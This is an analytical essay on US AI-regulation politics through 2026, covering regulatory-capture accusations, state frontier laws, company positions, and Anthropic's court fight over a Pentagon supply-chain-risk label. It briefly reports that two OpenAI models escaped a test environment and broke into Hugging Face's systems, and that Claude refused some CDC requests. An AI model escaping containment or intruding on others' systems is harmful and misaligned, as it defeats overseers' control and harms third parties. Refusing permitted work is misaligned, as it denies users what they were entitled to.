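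The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023, soon after OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other executives asked Congress for regulation. He said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without large teams of lawyers and policy staff (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He thought the lobbying was aimed at open-source developers as well as start-ups. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, as a precedent. In his view, the banks' lawyers and lobbyists largely shaped it, and the biggest banks stayed as dominant as before.

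Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to tell Confino which AI companies he meant. He also had interests of his own as an investor in start-ups and a member of Meta's board.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted Sacks as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

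Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because most of those start-ups build products on Anthropic's models, and a company can want many such customers and few competitors that train their own models.

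The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the government. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reported Sacks's warning that a federal AI agency would resemble the offices that issue driving licences, with models stuck in long queues for approval while China went ahead without such limits. Sacks thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that whether regulation entrenches big companies depends on its content.

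Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He conceded that restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that diners are better off with the rules. However, a frontier AI lab costs much more to start than a restaurant, so the same compliance burden might matter more in a market with so few competitors.

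Sacks's warning about queues applies to licensing, and none of the three state frontier laws requires approval before a model's release. His claim about who caused the "frenzy" is also hard to accept, because most of the state AI laws that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked had nothing to do with frontier developers. But Anthropic helped pass SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, so it is partly responsible for the survival of state frontier rules.

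### Philanthropic money and policy staff

In the critics' version of Yandle's model, the Baptists are mostly researchers and campaigners connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic AI. In November 2025 Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced his figures to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

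The foundation told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The $1 billion is also a poor measure of political spending, because much of it pays for technical research. For example, Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI called in Redwood to analyse a security breach by OpenAI's own models.

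Some of the money reaches Congress more directly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays their salaries while they work in government offices and think tanks, which federal law permits. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that by autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna organisation, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders.

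Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen fellows for ideology and that the host offices direct their work. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had given a similar answer in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), adding that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. These answers address direct instructions from funders, but a funder could also influence policy through who applies, since people who already think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to want such a fellowship. However, a source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published criticism of its arguments about AI catastrophe.

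The policy work that the Washington Examiner linked to fellows was about chip exports. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Such a bill threatens Nvidia's foreign sales but puts no compliance burden on small AI developers. The fellowships are therefore evidence that safety funders have access to Congress, but not that they have used it to make it harder for start-ups to compete.

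The financial link between safety groups and AI companies could soon become much closer. Most of Coefficient's money has so far come from Facebook shares. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* described an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in assets meant for philanthropy, most of it dependent on the two companies' share values. Coefficient is likely to receive some of this money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if Anthropic shareholders become major donors, the groups they fund will have a financial reason to favour rules that suit Anthropic, however sincere their staff are. In July 2026 Coefficient also hired its first head of public policy, whose job covers American AI policy and government relations,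 according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

### Where the companies stood

If strict AI rules are an entry barrier, then established companies should support them, and the rules should burden small firms more than large ones. The table tests the first prediction. A dash marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean the company was neutral.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
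|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave hesitant approval | Opposed unless amended | Raised concerns | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Lobbied against it, then asked for stronger rules in 2026 | Endorsed | — | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Counts it among the laws it has supported | — | — | — | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | — | — | — |
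| Federal frontier rules (2026) | Asked for mandatory rules | Wants a national standard, but reportedly disagreed over the Senate draft | — | — | — |

SB 1047 is the best test, because it was the strictest of the state bills and all five organisations took a position on it. The prediction that large companies would support strict rules does badly here. Google and Meta, by far the largest of the five, could most easily have paid for compliance, yet both resisted the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found no Big Tech company that publicly supported it. OpenAI (2024) sent a letter opposing it to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill.

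Anthropic, then a much smaller company, was the most favorable of the five toward the bill. Even so, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom only that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and that it was not certain. Amodei later explained in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the company had feared the bill's precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. A company that wanted rules to keep competitors out would have had less reason to object to rigid and expensive tests.

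The prediction fits the events of 2026 better. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit law, SB 315, while trade groups fought it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* noted that one opponent, Chamber of Progress, lists Google and Andreessen Horowitz among its partners. But a trade group's position is a poor guide to what its members want. The Nation (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, yet Anthropic ended up somewhat in favour of that bill.

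Sacks could answer that his charge was about Anthropic, which has backed state safety laws more consistently than the others. That fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs, but it also fits a company whose founders are worried about AI. SB 1047 favours the second explanation, because Anthropic was small enough in 2024 that the barrier to entry would probably have hurt it.

Yandle's model also fits the opponents of regulation. Start-ups attract sympathy, and a large company that dislikes a rule can object on their behalf. When OpenAI wanted fewer state requirements in 2025, it wrote to Newsom about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." NetChoice's *Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) likewise warned of disproportionate harm to start-ups and asked legislators at least to remove the audit requirement, which applies only to companies with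 more than $500 million in revenue.

### Who the thresholds exempt

The revenue thresholds are the strongest evidence against the view that the laws that passed are barriers to entry. The law firm Akerman estimates that SB 315 reaches "perhaps a dozen companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only developers above $500 million in revenue need the annual audit. Amodei slightly overstated SB 53's exemption when he described it as covering every company below that line. The law keeps some lighter duties for smaller developers that train models above its computing threshold, though very few start-ups do so.

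A revenue threshold that exempts small companies can still leave a barrier for companies just above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits, monitoring and paperwork cost every covered company $10 million a year. A company just above the threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on them. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn relayed, so it would spend about 0.015%. The smaller company's share would be 130 times as large. Real costs probably rise with the number of models a company trains, so this example overstates the difference, but the relative burden is still heaviest for companies that have just become serious competitors.

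How much this matters depends on how long a competitor stays near the threshold. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A rival that grew this fast would soon find a $10 million bill trivial. A new laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would not need an audit, however capable its models were. This exemption is a gap in the law from a safety point of view, and an incumbent trying to keep such a laboratory out would oppose it.

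The critics have a stronger case on open models. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Precautionary Empire* described SB 1047 as "banning open source" and argued that some versions would have burdened research labs, individual coders and hobbyists as heavily as large companies. The bill did not ban open source, but a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded and has little control over how they modify them. A duty to prevent catastrophic harm, with liability for failure, is therefore riskier for someone who releases an open model than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because an open developer can publish a safety framework or report an incident about as easily as a closed one.

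So the entry-barrier account fits a bill that Newsom vetoed, and that most of the supposed beneficiaries opposed, better than it fits the laws that were enacted. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the critics can show that Anthropic acted to get a law passed, but they have not shown that the law moved policy away from the public interest.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI is a harder case because in 2026 it began asking for strict rules that it had previously resisted. In July, two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*,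 noted that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told him that the new requirements could create a "moat" against newer companies and could also be necessary.

On 9 September OpenAI extended the request to Congress. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements before Congress adjourned, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the appeal to the company's own rogue agents. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices the same day, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

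A wish to keep out start-ups fits Lehane's text least well of the possible motives. He wrote that the rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also said that safety policy should not become a way to restrict open models. Such statements are easy to make, but an incumbent that wanted the rules to keep out start-ups would have had to argue for wider coverage at some point.

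OpenAI's call for "capability-based" regulation could still create a barrier to entry. The state laws set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, whereas a capability threshold could cover a laboratory with almost no revenue if its model was good enough. Lehane expects other developers' models, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, so a threshold fixed at today's capabilities would cover more and more of them. This design also has a sound safety reason, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. OpenAI's motive would be easier to judge if we knew whether its lobbyists ask for a threshold that rises over time, and whether they accept a revenue exemption.

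OpenAI may also want to raise costs for its closest rivals rather than for start-ups. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, the company said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for monitoring loses little from a law that makes everyone else pay for it too. But a company that sincerely thinks monitoring is necessary would want the same law, partly because it would risk falling behind if it were the only one to slow down.

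Preemption is a more plausible motive than keeping out start-ups, and OpenAI was interested in a single national standard before the July incident. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, proposed a federal framework built on the state laws. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later turns into a national one. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to work towards such a "de facto" standard. OpenAI could therefore be supporting state laws to get a single rulebook it can accept. Lehane wrote that states should keep acting "until Congress acts", but did not say whether they should remain free to go further afterwards.

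The evidence for conviction is mostly what OpenAI did with its own models. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. These decisions cost money, and no law required them. But they came when OpenAI badly needed to reassure regulators and investors, so a company concerned only with its reputation might have done the same.

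OpenAI's endorsements are weaker evidence. Lehane announced support for four California bills that had already passed the legislature. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had first lobbied against it.

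A company could have supported the September Senate draft for either its strong duties or its override of state laws. OpenAI's response to a federal bill with the same duties that left states free to add their own would be better evidence of its aims. If OpenAI lobbied for that bill, preemption would look like a minor part of its motive, and if it worked to kill the bill, preemption would look like the main one.

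Another useful test is whether OpenAI supports letting regulators block a model's release, which would burden it far more than paperwork would. In June the company wanted mandatory federal evaluations but argued that regulators should not decide whether a model could be deployed, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). By September Lehane was writing that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them against a company that disagreed.

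## The case that government punished a company for its safety limits

Both versions of the capture argument assume that companies put pressure on government. In February 2026 the Trump administration instead put pressure on a company, labelling Anthropic a national security risk after it refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. Critics see this as political retaliation, and think it helps to explain weak AI law because it showed other developers that the government might punish them for insisting on safety limits. The administration's defenders say the Pentagon dropped a supplier that wanted a say in how the military fights.

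Two federal courts ruled on the dispute within a month of each other. Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

### A disagreement over two uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses including offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see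 how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon AI contract, so the demand did not single out Anthropic. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

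The emails stayed polite, but the argument became public. Amodei published a long essay in January and gave an interview to the New York Times in February, and newspapers quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 24 February the two men met. Hegseth praised Claude, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

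One of the government's threats implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and the other that it was so essential that the government had to seize control of its terms. It is hard to believe both, so the threats make more sense as bargaining tactics than as security assessments. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

### The posts and what followed

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing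 business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March about the risk Anthropic posed, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

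Agencies with no military role quickly obeyed the President's post. Lin's order lists the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing regulator among those that cut off Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

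Most of that loss probably never happened, because on 26 March Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing. Government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin replied that growth under an injunction is weak evidence of what would have happened without one. That seems right, but it also leaves the size of the threatened harm uncertain. Given the company's revenue by August, a loss of a few billion would have hurt it but not necessarily endangered it.

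Lin's injunction did not cover a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under another law. Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. With the United States at war with Iran, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply, MeriTalk reported. Because the designation stayed in force, defence contractors have had to keep Claude out of their military work since March.

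### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws because each gives him a separate power to exclude suppliers. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the defence code, in 2010 because it feared that hostile actors would tamper with military technology. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) called the use of this law against Anthropic unprecedented. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to exclusions under that act, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

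| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026: Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found for the Pentagon; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented |
| What the court reviewed | Both posts and the section 3252 designation | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
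| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to warn Anthropic first | Notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

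Lin decided the case without a trial because she found the important facts were not in dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have, not just could have, done the same thing without the speech.

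Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael cited the company's growing hostility "through the press" in his memo as a reason to distrust it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without recording any security concern. She found the government's fear of sabotage hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email, or with the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its powerful new model, Mythos.

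The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read that law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at openly refusing to sign a contract. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that claim. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules required. It gave Congress no discussion of less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

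Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

Katsas was interpreting a broader law. He read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a supplier can create a supply chain risk without bad intent. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

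Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber". Lin had considered a similar argument and thought it weak, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Katsas was also much more willing than Lin to let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude for a narrower remedy. He concluded that the lack of an earlier warning had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth had considered the company's reply and rejected it in June.

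Henderson thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that any supplier that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems more natural, because nearly all software has limits on what it will do, and under Katsas's definitions enforcing ordinary licence terms could count as a security threat. But the 2018 law covers "any person", whereas section 3252 covers only adversaries, so its text gave Katsas more room for a broad reading than Lin had.

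CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. So did TechNet, which had opposed California's SB 1047, along with civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket lists one outside brief for the Pentagon. This shows that many companies with little enthusiasm for AI regulation feared the power Hegseth was claiming, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was right on the law.

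The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, and it did not have to decide whether Trump's order to civilian agencies was lawful. The courts' main disagreement is about why Hegseth acted, even though the Pentagon justified both designations with Michael's memo.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in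 mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government has also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What a military buyer may refuse

The Pentagon had good reason to dislike Anthropic's terms. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders offered in December to allow exceptions to one of their limits if officials called to ask in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but commanders would not want to call a software company for permission during an operation.

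On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation, and Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Still, an official who had just heard about the question could reasonably have worried. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the appeals court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users. In the best-documented case, which was fairly mild, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025,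 and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Another argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic, since voters choose the President, who appoints the Secretary, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the President, and wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the case.

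Amodei replied in part that the law had not caught up, which connects the dispute to the absence of AI legislation. If Congress had prohibited AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it and Anthropic would not have needed its own clause. In effect, Anthropic was using a contract to do what a statute would normally do. The Pentagon could fairly object to a private company taking on that role, but neither side could quickly get Congress to pass such a law.

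All of this justifies refusing to buy Claude, and probably telling contractors to remove it from military systems. It does much less to justify what Trump and Hegseth announced. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules might not reach Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. Subcontracting on weapons systems also cannot explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

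The argument that AI is unpredictable has a similar problem. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in Lin's court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. To justify singling out Anthropic, the Pentagon would need a reason to distrust that company in particular, and the argument would again depend on what Anthropic had done to lose its trust.

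### Refusal or criticism

The timing suggests that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term set off the designation. Hegseth made his threat conditional on that refusal two days before Amodei's public statement. In April, all three D.C. Circuit judges, including Henderson, described the refusal as the impetus for the designation in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

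Lin thought the government had conceded that signing would not have saved Anthropic, because its lawyers said in a filing that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. This inference is one of the weaker steps in her opinion. Lawyers defending a decision months later may give reasons that did not motivate it, as she found elsewhere in the case. The ultimatum is better evidence of what Hegseth wanted in February.

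But the threat of 24 February also came after weeks of press coverage, and the records contain no security concern from before the argument became public. Michael then cited Anthropic's public statements in his memo as a reason for the designation. This written admission that criticism counted against the company is unusually strong evidence of retaliation, because observers usually have to infer the motive.

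Most plausibly, Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to act, and its public criticism made the response much harsher. Had the company refused quietly, it might still have lost its contract and perhaps received the 2018 designation too, but it is hard to imagine the President banning Claude from every agency. If so, Katsas was largely right about what triggered the response, and Lin was right about its scale. Under Lin's test, Anthropic would then win on the broader measures, because the government had to show that it would have taken them without the criticism.

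### The export order and the FTC subpoenas

After Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon, the Commerce Department used export control powers on 12 June to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock (2026) explained in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the research group LawAI, that this effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. He called the response "heavy-handed" and objected that officials had improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process.

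The government's stated worry in the June order was that Fable was too dangerous, whereas in February it had punished Anthropic for being too cautious, so hostility to safety limits cannot explain both actions. Hostility to Anthropic could explain both, as the Fable order hit only that company, without normal procedure, less than four months after the President had denounced it. But alarm about cyberattacks explains the order at least as well. Officials had become much more worried about frontier models since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and according to Bullock some were considering mandatory licences. They were also working with Anthropic on Mythos during those months.

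Bullock was undecided about whether the order was wise, because that depended on how serious the underlying vulnerability was. By December the public could use a later version, Fable 5.2. There is no case of a rival's model with the same abilities and the same flaw to show how the Commerce Department would have treated it. For now the order is better evidence that the government lacks a proper law for dangerous models than that it was retaliating.

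The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation had begun that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

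This looks much more like ordinary enforcement. The FTC was using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and it had real incidents to investigate. OpenAI's presence on the list is only limited evidence against retaliation. By October OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, so an agency that wanted to punish companies for supporting regulation might have chosen the same two. A more useful comparison is with companies that had similar incidents but had kept quiet about regulation. If the FTC pursued them just as hard, targeting would be unlikely. Even a legitimate investigation can burden a company that has annoyed the White House, so the outcome will matter more than the subpoenas.

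### A contract is not a bill

Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's position on military uses of AI. Even if she is right, her ruling does not show that the government punished the company for supporting AI legislation. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's support for regulation, agreed that it was protected speech, and found that it was not the reason for the exclusion.

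The order of events mostly supports the D.C. Circuit on this point. The Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, the same month the Senate struck out the moratorium that the company had opposed. In August the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic for its lobbying would hardly have expanded its business with the company then.

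Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's support for AI regulation contributed to its punishment. David Sacks, a senior White House adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025, before the contract dispute became public. His accusation shows that he resented Anthropic's lobbying, and that resentment may have made other officials readier to believe the worst of the company. In an internal message on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. But he was guessing at his opponents' motives on the day they blacklisted his company, and neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions legislation.

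OpenAI offers a partial comparison. It announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its own, and it has not received a supply chain designation since calling for mandatory rules in September. This suggests a company can call for regulation without being treated as Anthropic was, although the White House had become more interested in oversight by September.

What other developers should have learned from the dispute depends on what the government was punishing. If it was punishing limits on military use, a company could accept the Pentagon's terms and still lobby for audits, incident reports or liability. If it was punishing safety advocacy in general, the cautious choice would be to stay out of legislation. The evidence for the first interpretation is much stronger. Executives who could not tell which was true may still have become more cautious, but showing that the dispute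 weakened AI law would require evidence that a company or lawmaker acted differently because of it.

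## The case that the language of safety failed

Some people who want stronger AI law blame their own side's choice of words. Campaigners for rules on frontier AI have mostly talked about safety and catastrophic risk rather than jobs, children, security or consumer harm. These critics think the public was ready to support strong rules, but the language of safety put off the legislators who had to pass them.

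Critics of safety language usually make four claims. Legislators find catastrophic risk too speculative to act on. "Safety" has become a partisan word, which Republicans associate with censorship and overregulation. Talk of extinction has divided safety advocates from people who work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. And warnings of extreme danger help the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. A change of language can fix one of these problems and leave another. For example, someone who warns about biological weapons instead of rogue AI sounds less speculative, but still makes the technology sound very powerful.

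### Too speculative to act on

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Scott Wiener that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Governor Newsom drew the same contrast at a conference the next month, shortly before he vetoed the bill. Some journalists had been even more dismissive. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that answers such critics, quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

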